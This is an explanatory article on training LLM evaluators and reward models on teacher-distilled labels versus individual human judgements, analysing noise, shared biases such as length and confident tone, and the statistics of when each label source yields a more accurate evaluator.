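# Training LLM evaluators on model-distilled labels instead of individual human judgements: effects on consistency and bias

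## What LLM evaluators are trained on

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a very large body of text to produce more of it. An LLM evaluator is an LLM that reads answers, usually from other language models, and scores them, ranks them or comments on them. Researchers use evaluators to compare models on questions that have no answer key. Developers also use them during training, where the evaluator's score is the reward that another model learns to raise. An evaluator used this way is called a reward model. Many papers call any evaluator a "judge". In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attribute the appeal of LLM evaluators to the weaknesses of the alternatives. Human experts read with understanding, but they are expensive and not always consistent. Automatic measures such as BLEU, which counts the words a text shares with a reference text,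 are cheap but miss most of what makes an answer good.

Suppose someone asks how to stop pasta from sticking together. Answer A says in one sentence to use a large pot of water and stir for the first two minutes. Answer B opens with a friendly line and gives five numbered tips. These include A's advice, but also a spoonful of olive oil in the water, which does little because the oil floats. Someone in a hurry may prefer A, a beginner may like the detail in B, and a cook may mark B down for the oil. The evaluator has to return a verdict even when readers disagree like this.

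In a pairwise choice, an LLM evaluator is given two answers and picks the better one. Some prompts also allow a tie, and some split the tie into "both good" and "both bad". In single-answer scoring, or pointwise evaluation, the evaluator is given one answer and returns a number, often from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10, or a yes or no against a stated criterion. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that language models agree with people more on pairwise choices than on scores. But a verdict that A beats B doesn't show whether A is good. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about training, that an evaluator can rank two answers correctly and still set the wrong threshold for an acceptable answer.

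A prompted evaluator is an unmodified general-purpose model given instructions, such as to say which of two answers to a question is better and why. A trained evaluator is a model that developers have fine-tuned, meaning that they continued an existing model's training on examples of evaluation. The output it learns to reproduce for each example is called the target. A target may be a choice, a score, a written reason or a mix of these, and the judgement it contains is called the label.

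Some reward models do away with words altogether. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes the standard construction: remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number $s$ for each answer. Training then follows the Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each training step nudges the two scores so that the recorded winner becomes more probable. A reward model of this kind needs nothing except a winner for each pair. An evaluator that explains itself needs explanations to learn from, and a bare vote does not contain one.

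### Aggregating, standardising and distilling

The simplest kind of label is an individual label, which is one person's unaltered judgement of one example. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, collects many such labels. One early evaluator listed by Zangooei and colleagues is a version of the open model Vicuna trained on 20,000 of these votes. Before training, developers can aggregate, standardise or distil labels. They often do all three together, and papers seldom distinguish them, but each can be done without the others.

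Aggregating merges several judgements of the same example into one. If two out of three people prefer the long pasta answer, a majority vote records B and drops the dissent, while a soft label records a probability of 0.67 for B. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists majority human voting as the source of the labels in HelpSteer3, a 2025 dataset. It also lists a writing benchmark in which a single person judged each item. Majority voting among people involves no teacher model and needs no change of format.

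Standardising converts judgements from any source to a common scale, rubric or format. To build their evaluator Auto-J, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, gathered public datasets of human preferences on chatbot answers, summaries and safety. Before a teacher model processed any of the data, they converted every item to a query, two responses and a label of 1, 2 or tie. Zangooei and colleagues similarly used a threshold to convert a dataset's numeric scores to pass or fail.

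In distillation, a teacher model makes the judgements and the evaluator is trained to reproduce them. These judgements can be in different formats. EasyJudge, a 2025 evaluator, was trained on 15,000 judgements by OpenAI's GPT-4, which included both scores for single answers and choices between pairs. Its developers trained one model on each type and merged the models' weights, rather than converting the judgements to a common format.

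Labels can be both distilled and aggregated. For one of their criteria, whether a text reads as machine-written, Zangooei and colleagues took the majority vote of five LLMs, with no person involved. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used labels from both people and many models, all in the same format and based on nearly the same written guideline. The models' version left out the passages on consulting an LLM and, for models that could not browse, on searching the web.

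It is important to separate these three changes because a typical distilled dataset differs from raw human votes in all of them at once. One teacher model replaces many voters, applies one set of criteria, and gives its verdicts in one format. An evaluator trained on such data may be more consistent, meaning that it gives the same verdict when only something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the two answers. That improvement could come from the teacher or from the uniform format, and the only way to find out is to compare datasets that differ in one of these changes at a time.

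Label errors also come in two kinds, noise and bias. Noise varies from one judgement to the next, as when tired labellers click the wrong option, and averaging tends to cancel it. Bias pushes judgements in the same direction each time, so averaging does not remove it. For example, a preference for numbered lists can repeatedly favour responses that use them. Bias is called partiality when it favours or disfavours a source, a group of people or a style regardless of merit. Any of the three operations can reduce one kind of error while leaving the other unchanged or making it worse.

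### How a teacher's judgements become training data

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write an evaluator as a function:

$$(v, y) = M(q, r_0, r_1, e)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the two answers, and $e$ holds extra material such as criteria or a reference answer. The evaluator $M$ returns feedback $v$, its written reason, and a verdict $y$, which is 0 or 1 according to which answer is better. In the pasta case $e$ might read "accuracy counts before detail", $v$ might point out that oil in the water does little, and $y$ would be 0, for answer A. A teacher $M_t$ that works through many such inputs produces the training set

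$$\mathcal{D}_t = \{(q, r_0, r_1, e), (v_t, y_t)\},$$

and developers fine-tune a smaller student model $M_s$ on it. Liu and colleagues call the student a proxy judge, since it stands in for the expensive one.

Building the training set starts with collecting questions and answers of uneven quality. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from fourteen models, ranging from half-trained small ones to commercial systems, to train an evaluator to spot fatal mistakes in step-by-step instructions. The teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-5, then listed the critical failures in each answer, and any answer with at least one counted as failed, which produced 73,000 judgements. Teachers usually write their reasoning before the verdict so that the student model learns to do the same.

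The teacher's labels are then filtered, and methods vary considerably. One common test swaps the order of the two answers and discards the case if the teacher's verdict changes. Another discards the case if the teacher contradicts the dataset's existing label. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) used the second test and hid the existing label from the teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so that it had to reason towards a verdict rather than justify a known one. Of 41,388 cases, 30,310 survived. In about three quarters of the rejected cases, or roughly a fifth of all cases, the teacher preferred the opposite answer to the one the existing label favoured. This kind of filter removes many mistakes, but it also removes contested cases, where an evaluator presumably most needs guidance, and it does not show whether the teacher or the original label was wrong.

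Fine-tuning on what remains is ordinary next-word training. The student sees the input and learns to make the teacher's text probable, which amounts to minimising

$$-\sum_{\mathcal{D}_t} \log p_\theta(v_t, y_t \mid q, r_0, r_1, e),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters. The loss usually covers only the output, so the student does not learn to write questions. Many developers add a copy of each pair with the answers swapped and the label reversed, to discourage a habit of picking whichever answer comes first. *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark of interactive dashboards, turned 255 teacher-labelled pairs into 510 examples in this way, and training an 8-billion-parameter evaluator on them took about 50 minutes on a single graphics processor.

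Several recent pipelines add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the student writes its own reasoning and is rewarded when its verdict matches the label. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), reasoning evaluators learned to imitate a teacher's thinking and labels before this stage. Imitating the teacher's reasoning first seems to help. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) compared starting points for the same reinforcement stage and found that a student trained only on bare verdicts behaved like a simple classifier and showed more bias than students that had started from a teacher's written reasoning. The choice of teacher also affected the results, with GPT-4o the best overall.

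The last step is to test the student, and the result depends on whether it is compared with its teacher or with people. On 200 examples that three people had labelled, Chang and colleagues' student agreed with its teacher, GPT-5, 90.5% of the time and with the human majority 80.5% of the time. GPT-5 matched the majority on 83.0%, and individual labellers matched their colleagues on 84.7% to 88.5%. Agreement with the teacher measures how faithfully the student copied it, and shared mistakes count as agreement. The 2.5-point gap between student and teacher in matching the human majority is only five examples out of 200, too few to conclude much from.

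### Prometheus, step by step

In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) wanted to build an open evaluator that could apply any rubric a user supplied. A rubric describes one criterion, such as whether a child could read the answer, and what earns each score from 1 to 5. The team wrote 50 rubrics by hand. GPT-4 then wrote and paraphrased new ones, working from four examples at a time, until there were 1,000. For each rubric, it wrote 20 questions the rubric would apply to, and for each question, five answers with feedback, one at each score. The dataset, called the Feedback Collection, has 100,000 examples, with 20,000 at each score so that the model trained on them would gain nothing by favouring one score. The team also aimed for similar answer lengths across the scores, so that the model would not learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

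In the last stage, Kim and colleagues fixed a score first, such as 3, and then had GPT-4 write an answer that would earn it, with feedback to match. The label is therefore the score the answer was meant to earn, and the answer may be better or worse than that. When GPT-4 later scored test answers made the same way, its scores correlated with the intended ones at only about 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Prometheus, a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model, reached 0.86. Kim and colleagues call its higher correlation natural, since Prometheus had trained on data of this kind.

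On three external benchmarks, the correlation between Prometheus's scores and GPT-4's fell to about 0.47, while repeated runs of GPT-4 correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.95. Prometheus's correlation with human scores was 0.897, slightly above GPT-4's 0.882. That result is weak evidence by itself because it rests on 45 items, none of them about coding or mathematics.

Kim and colleagues also tested the parts of the training recipe separately, using the smaller 7-billion-parameter version. Removing written feedback from the training targets lowered correlation from 0.847 to 0.673 on new rubrics in their own test, and from 0.457 to 0.413 on Vicuna Bench, an outside set. Removing the reference answer instead lowered the correlations further, to 0.626 and 0.349. The teacher's written feedback therefore helped much more on familiar material than on the outside set, where the reference answer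 mattered more.

The paper's comparison of Prometheus, which was trained on distilled labels, with SteamSHP, a reward model trained on human preference data, gives little evidence about which kind of label is better, because the two have different base models. On a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, Prometheus picked the preferred answer 57.7% of the time and SteamSHP 44.8%. But the base model of Prometheus scored 52.3% before any training as an evaluator, so more than half of the gap was there before that training.

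### Who labelled PandaLM and Auto-J

*PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, June 2023) came a few months before Prometheus and trained its evaluator on labels distilled from GPT-3.5. The team took instructions from an existing set of 52,000, had five small open models answer them, and used GPT-3.5 to compare the answers. Each training target contains a verdict, a short reason and a reference answer. GPT-3.5 favoured answers in certain positions even with careful prompts, so the team dropped every case in which swapping the order changed the verdict, leaving 300,000 examples. They used human labels only for testing. Three trained annotators independently labelled 2,500 examples, and the team kept the 1,000 or so on which they agreed closely, which left the hard cases out of the test set.

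Later papers disagree about whether Auto-J was trained on human or model judgements. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) lists its annotation as "Human" in a table of four trained evaluators, while *Self-Judge* (2024) describes it as distilled from GPT-4. The account by Li and colleagues mostly supports the second description. GPT-4 wrote all the judgements. For the pairwise data, Li and colleagues discarded any judgement whose verdict disagreed with the existing human label, which left 3,436 examples. The verdicts in those examples therefore match a human label, but the reasons come only from GPT-4. The other 960 examples, each a single answer with a critique and a rating, had no such human check. For these, GPT-4 wrote one critique with the scenario's criteria and one without, then combined them and gave a rating.

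Classifying labels as either human-made or machine-made is too coarse, because a single training target can combine a person's verdict with a machine-written reason. An evaluator trained on both may pick up habits from either.

### Why developers choose distilled labels

Nearly every paper gives cost as the first reason for using model labels. Chang and colleagues spent $3,600 to have three people each label 200 examples, about six dollars a judgement. GPT-5 judged 7,000 answers for around $15, or a fifth of a cent each. Their student model needed 73,000 judgements, which would have cost over $400,000 at the human rate. Model labelling is also faster, and Wang and colleagues call collecting millions of human targets impractical.

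Labels from a teacher model are also attractive because they are uniform and come with explanations. Under a single prompt, the teacher uses the same rubric and layout throughout, and it gives a reason for every verdict without extra pay. Some human datasets also include reasons. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) used the written rationales in HelpSteer3 to train evaluators, but the data needed cleaning first. After ties and multilingual items were removed, about 35% of the rows were exact duplicates, and more than half of the remaining validation examples also appeared in the training set. Some developers also cite quality as a reason to prefer model labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that evaluators fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit the annotators' biases and inconsistencies.

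Developers also want an evaluator they can run themselves. A commercial model behind an interface can change without notice, which spoils comparisons over time, and outsiders cannot inspect it. Kim and colleagues gave these as reasons for Prometheus, along with the price of GPT-4, which was over $2,000 to evaluate four model variants in four sizes on 1,000 items. If that means 16,000 judgements, each cost about 12 cents, nearly sixty times what Chang and colleagues paid for GPT-5. The tasks differ, so the ratio is rough, but running costs are clearly a somewhat weaker reason than they were in 2023. Control remains as good a reason as before to train one's own evaluator, but it would apply equally if people had written every label.

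A small trained evaluator can also outperform much larger prompted models on a narrow task. Zangooei and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model separately for each of six yes-or-no criteria, including hallucination and unsafe content. The trained models averaged 90.4 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on passing and failing answers. The best of three much larger prompted models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 78.6, although both Gemini and GPT 5.6 beat the small model on the correct use of tool parameters. The test items came from the same datasets as the training items, which favours the trained models. Most of the verdicts in the training data came from the source datasets, and DeepSeek-R1 supplied a written reason for an original item only where the student could not reach the correct verdict alone. This method relies on a teacher much less than the Prometheus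 recipe does.

### Licences and copied errors

Commercial providers may restrict how customers use a model's output, and training another model on it is a sensitive use. *TraceForge* (2026), a method for training reasoning models in general, uses training examples only from Qwen3.8-Max because that model's terms permit such use. The paper treats text from Claude or OpenAI models as a legal risk. Developers of evaluators face the same choice, since the best available teacher may not be one whose output they can lawfully train on.

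The teacher also makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues found wrong or biased labels in their teacher's data, and made filtering them out the first task of their method. It is hard to tell how many errors a dataset contains without a trustworthy reference. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* replaced the human votes on a large set of Chatbot Arena comparisons with LLM labels, which matched the votes 68% of the time. Because a single visitor's vote is itself unreliable, even a flawless evaluator would contradict many of the votes, so the 32% disagreement is not an error rate for the LLM labels.

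The effect of a teacher model's labeling errors on the student evaluator depends on their pattern. Scattered errors don't push the student in any particular direction, and with enough examples it may average them out. But if the teacher favors numbered lists, the student sees that preference in thousands of labels, with nothing to mark it as a mistake. The student will then choose a long, numbered answer for its layout despite a flaw in the content. Filtering out labels that change when the two answers are swapped doesn't remove this bias, because the teacher prefers the list in either position.

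A cheaper source can sometimes produce better training labels than a strong teacher model. In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), a model wrote 80 small programs that evaluate answers. These programs relabelled 20,000 pairs that GPT-4 had already labelled, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. Reward models trained on the programs' labels scored about four points higher on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, than models trained on GPT-4's labels. Both used the same 3-billion-parameter base model, so the difference comes from the labels.

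### How common the practice is

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes two main ways to train evaluators that handle images as well as text: collecting human preferences at scale, or distilling large closed models such as GPT and Claude. Of the 14 open text evaluators listed by Zangooei and colleagues, seven learned from verdicts or reasons written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and only one, the 2023 Vicuna model, learned from human votes alone. These counts are rough because the list is a selection that favours well-known evaluators.

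The entries also show a change of method. Eight are dated 2025 or 2026, though JudgeLM first appeared in 2023. Three of these, JudgeLM, EasyJudge and TRACT, have GPT-4's text as a stated source of supervision, and TRACT then learns from its own reasoning as well. The other five train on preferences or rewards, so the student learns its own way of reaching a verdict. This reduces the share of teacher-written text in the training targets, but it does not remove the teacher's influence on the verdicts, because the reward still depends on a label that someone or something has to supply.

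Outright distillation has also continued, with newer teachers. Besides the GPT-5 and DeepSeek cases, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) used the open model Qwen3.5-397B to write criteria, a verdict on each criterion and a final preference for pairs from four public datasets. The paper kept about 109,000 cases after discarding those in which the model's preference contradicted the existing label. GPT-4 is no longer the dominant teacher, as it was in 2023, and two of these recent teachers are open models from Chinese developers. The September 2026 evaluators trained on HelpSteer3 instead took both preferences and reasons from people.

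## Noise and bias in individual human labels

Replacing human labels with distilled ones makes sense only if the distilled labels contain less error. Human labels contain noise, which averaging reduces, and shared biases, which averaging does not remove.

### How much raters disagree

Human raters often disagree, even with detailed instructions. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, had 31 language models answer 90 questions about Korea. Two people from a group of fifteen then scored each answer from 1 to 5. The raters had a rubric, a reference answer worth 5 points and half an hour of training, and they had to justify every score. Their two scores were identical in only 52.2% of cases, one point apart in 30.7% and at least two points apart in 17.1%.

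These figures give a rough estimate of the noise. If two raters have the same average and err independently, the expected squared difference between their scores is twice the variance of one rater's noise. Counting every gap of two points or more as exactly two, the mean squared difference is 0.307 × 1 + 0.171 × 4, or about 0.99. One rater's noise therefore has a variance of at least about 0.5, which is a standard deviation of about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Son and colleagues attribute some of the large gaps to carelessness, since some raters gave several answers the same score after very little reading. But carelessness alone would not explain why the raters agreed most on the worst answers and least on the best.

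Choosing between two answers leaves less room for disagreement than scoring does. For *RMB*, a benchmark of reward models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had three students compare pairs of answers, with no ties allowed. For each question, the students received a list of model-written criteria and picked the five they thought mattered most. Their agreement was 70% on which answer was more helpful and 86% on which was less harmful. Zhou and colleagues do not say how they measured agreement, but if it is the share of pairs on which two students made the same choice, guessing would give 50%.

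Agreement can be converted to accuracy under two assumptions, that every pair has a right answer and that people err independently. If each person is right with probability $p$, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

An agreement rate of 70% then implies that each student was right about 82% of the time, and 86% implies about 92%. If the students share a bias, they also agree on wrong answers, and their true accuracy is lower than these figures.

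Human raters disagree more when the answers they compare are more alike. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, twenty graduate-level raters compared answers to 50 questions. Two different raters judged each pair, seeing the answers in opposite orders. Their verdicts conflicted for 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and for 33.2% when one capable model wrote all the answers. Raters spent over ten minutes on the average single-model pair, so haste is not an obvious explanation. Human labels may well become noisier as models improve, because more comparisons will be between two good answers.

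Noisy labels can still be useful for training. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports moderate agreement among people judging whether prompts were harmful, with a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The prompts were borderline by design, since they came from cases that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Replacing the dataset's original labels with the aggregated human ones still raised a new classifier's mean F1 score slightly, from 0.800 to 0.811 on the same prompts.

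People also disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, 20% of such pairs differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 16.7% of ratings on prompts with equivalent meaning differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

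This inconsistency may bias the labels as well as add noise. The more inconsistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the errors tend to be permissive. A ceiling effect could explain part of the pattern, though, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

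In all these figures, any difference between raters counts as error, but some differences reflect different needs or values. The hurried reader and the beginner, for example, want different pasta answers, and neither is wrong.

### Biases that raters share

Researchers have studied length bias the most. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which annotators tended to choose the longer answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that crowdworkers' quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. The size of the effect varies a lot, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a weak link between length and the chance of being chosen in a set of human preferences. A link between length and preference doesn't prove bias, because a longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs.

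Controlled pairs separate the two explanations better. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human choice, at −0.12 on average across the five features. In ordinary training data, by contrast, when only one of the two answers had a structure such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and they chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. Some of the apparent preference for jargon or length in ordinary data may therefore be a preference for better answers that happen to have these features.

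The evidence on confident tone is stronger, because Hosking and colleagues had a separate estimate of the truth. They instructed models to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers, who did not see that instruction, marked factual errors in the answers and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues then checked about 300 of the answers themselves.

| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Expert check found factual errors in |
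|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The experts were the researchers, so their labels are not fully independent of the hypothesis, but the gap between their labels and the crowdworkers' is very large. Adding crowdworkers would not close it, because when most workers miss an error, a majority vote is more likely to miss it than a single worker is.

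Apparent authority has a similar effect on people who do not check citations. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one or five, and made some of the citations random. Citations raised trust even when they were random, and people who checked them reported less trust. Specialists seem less easily swayed by the number of citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, labelled by 102 researchers who had access to the sources. A rise of one standard deviation in the difference in citation count lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 3.5 percentage points, while the same rise in the variety of sources increased it by 1.8 points. Length had no significant effect. The two studies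 measured different outcomes, trust and preference, so their results don't conflict, but they suggest that the choice of labellers affects the bias in the labels as well as the noise.

### The argument for distilled labels

The case for training on a teacher's labels has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Individual human labels are noisy.
2. The teacher's labels are less noisy.
3. The teacher's bias adds less error than the switch removes in noise.
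4. Therefore an evaluator trained on the teacher's labels makes smaller errors than one trained on human labels.

The evidence above supports the claim that human labels are noisy, but whether a teacher model's labels are less noisy depends on the model and on the difficulty of the comparison. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* gave thirteen language models the same swapped-order test as its human raters. On the easy pairs, seven of the thirteen were inconsistent less often than people, whose rate was 14.5%. On the hard pairs, only three were, one of them by a tenth of a percentage point. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was inconsistent on 25.0% of hard pairs, against 33.2% for people. This comparison favours the models because each model was compared with itself, while the human figure compares two different people.

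More recent models do well when given detailed definitions. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 the same long definition of each category of harm. The three models were unanimous more often than three human annotators in all three categories. In 91 cases, the majority of the models and the majority of the people disagreed about a user's intent. Two human mistakes recurred in these cases, one of which was reacting to surface signs of harm. However, models with similar training may share mistakes, so their unanimity is weaker evidence that they are right than it looks.

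The premise about the teacher's bias has the least support. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, commercial models of the kind developers use as teachers. The models chose the flattering version of an answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Their choices also differed from people's on length and vagueness. Across all features and models tested, including reward models, the model's choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of those conflicts must come from noise in the three-person majorities, but noise would not make the models choose flattering answers so often.

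Hou and colleagues found a similar pattern with four open models. A given increase in the variety of an answer's sources raised its chances of being chosen by 1.8 points with researchers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the models. Two of the models also strongly preferred longer answers, and telling the models to ignore length left at least 97% of their decisions unchanged.

A teacher model doesn't necessarily correct human biases either. Son and colleagues planted factual errors in 54 good answers and had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write feedback on them. Each model noticed only 9 of the errors. Both models date from 2024, and newer teachers may catch many more, but developers who hope a teacher will catch confident mistakes need to test whether it does.

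### Bias, variance and the number of labels

To compare bias with noise, both have to be on the same scale. Squared error provides one. Let $f(x)$ be the true quality of an answer $x$, and let $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$ be a new judgement of it, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the score from an evaluator trained on a random sample of labels. The expected squared error is then

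$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat f(x))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)] - f(x)\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big) + \sigma^2.$$

The squared bias, $(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)] - f(x))^2$, measures how far the evaluator's average score over possible training samples is from the truth. The variance, $\operatorname{Var}(\hat f(x))$, measures how much the score changes from one training sample to another. The irreducible noise, $\sigma^2$, is the variation in the test judgements that no evaluator can predict. In a test against single human votes, it adds the same amount to every evaluator's measured error, whichever labels the evaluator was trained on.

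Independent noise in the training labels adds variance to the evaluator, which shrinks as the number of labels grows. Bias in the labels becomes bias in the evaluator, and collecting more labels doesn't reduce it. The main objection to the argument for distilled labels is that they remove noise that training on many labels would average out anyway, while adding the teacher model's bias.

The trade can be worked out for a single score. Suppose human labels have bias $b_h$ and noise variance $s_h^2$, and the teacher has bias $b_t$ and negligible noise. The average of $n$ independent human labels has an expected squared error of $b_h^2 + s_h^2/n$, and the teacher's label has $b_t^2$. If the teacher is the more biased of the two, people do better once

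$$n > \frac{s_h^2}{b_t^2 - b_h^2}.$$

Son and colleagues' figures give an estimated noise variance of 0.5. If people are unbiased and the teacher scores 0.3 points too high, the threshold is 5.6, so six human labels beat the teacher. If people also score 0.2 points too high, the threshold rises to ten. If their bias is as large as the teacher's, no number of human labels is enough.

A yes-or-no example shows the same thing without squared errors. Imagine 100 types of question. Each person is right 70% of the time on every type, independently of other people. The teacher is always right on 85 types and always wrong on the other 15. A single human label is clearly worse than the teacher's. The chance that a majority of $n$ people is right, for odd $n$, is

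$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{\,n-k}.$$

This comes to about 84% for five people, just below the teacher's 85%, and about 87% for seven. The better source therefore depends on how many labels the developer can afford. At the price Chang and colleagues paid for human judgements, seven labels would cost about $42 per question, and many projects will spend much less than that. But spending more on the teacher's labels would not fix any of the 15 types it gets wrong.

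An evaluator can learn the majority verdict for a type of question as well from one label on each of seven different questions as from seven labels on the same question, provided it treats the seven questions as the same type. With enough labels for every type, it could approach 100% accuracy even if the labels are only 70% accurate. In practice it will do worse on rare types, which have few labels to average, and when it wrongly treats two types as one.

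The crowdworkers' trust in assertive answers contradicts the example's assumption that people err independently. Suppose instead that each person is right 80% of the time on 80 of the types, and that a shared bias, such as a preference for a confident tone, cuts this to 30% on the other 20. A single human label is still right 70% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, but a majority vote is right more often than a single label on the 80 types and less often on the other 20.

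| Labels per question | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared bias on 20 types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 7 | 87% | 80% |
| 15 | 95% | 81% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

With the shared bias, adding votes makes the human majority more likely to be right on 80 types but more likely to be wrong on the other 20. The teacher, at 85%, is now more accurate than the majority at any number of labels. If the shared bias covered only ten types, the majority would approach 90% and overtake the teacher. With a large enough dataset, the comparison therefore depends on the biases of the humans and the teacher, not on noise.

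The developer could not detect the shared bias by measuring agreement. In this example, two people agree 58% of the time when their errors are independent and 66% of the time when they share the bias, even though the biased labels have the lower ceiling. To find the bias, the developer needs an outside check on the truth, such as the expert check of the assertive answers.

### When a model of a judge outperforms the judge

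A simple statistical model of a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinicians who had each used personality test scores to rate 861 psychiatric patients as more likely psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear formula for each clinician that predicted their ratings from the test scores. On average, the clinicians' ratings correlated with the patients' actual diagnoses at 0.28, and the formulas' predictions at 0.31. In *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions*, Robyn Dawes (1971) did the same with an admissions committee at the University of Oregon. The committee's ratings of applicants correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of them as students, and a linear model of the committee reached 0.25.

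Neither formula learned anything from the true outcomes. Each one applied the judge's own weights to every case in the same way, without the judge's lapses. The lens model equation, in the form that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964, shows when this helps:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

The equation treats a case as a set of measurable cues, such as an answer's length and the number of errors in it, and fits one linear formula to the true outcome and another to the judge's ratings. Its terms are all correlations:

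- $r_a$ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the true outcome.
- $R_e$ is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome from the cues.
- $R_s$ is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's ratings from the same cues. It falls when the judge is erratic.
- $G$ is the match between the two formulas' predictions, and so between the judge's weights and the right ones.
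- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge knows something about the outcome that the linear formula misses.

The model of the judge has an accuracy of $G R_e$, because it follows the judge's formula perfectly and ignores everything else. It therefore outperforms the judge when

$$G R_e (1 - R_s) > C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

The model is more accurate than the judge when the judge loses more accuracy by being erratic than they gain from knowledge outside the formula. Take $G = 0.8$, $R_e = 0.7$ and $R_s = 0.8$. If $C$ is zero, the judge's accuracy is 0.45 and the model's is 0.56. If $C$ is 0.3, the judge's accuracy is 0.58, slightly better than the model's.

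For LLM evaluators, the result mostly favours human labels. An evaluator trained on noisy individual labels may be more accurate than the people who gave them, even without a teacher model. The possible gain is largest when the labeller is inconsistent and vanishes as $R_s$ approaches 1, so a student has less to gain in this way from a highly consistent teacher than from an inconsistent person.

The result does not cover bias in the judge's weights. If a judge gives too much weight to length, so does the model of the judge, and the error appears in $G$ for both. Correlations are also unaffected by constant errors. If a judge scores every answer one point too high, $r_a$ stays the same, although the extra point could change which answers pass a fixed threshold.

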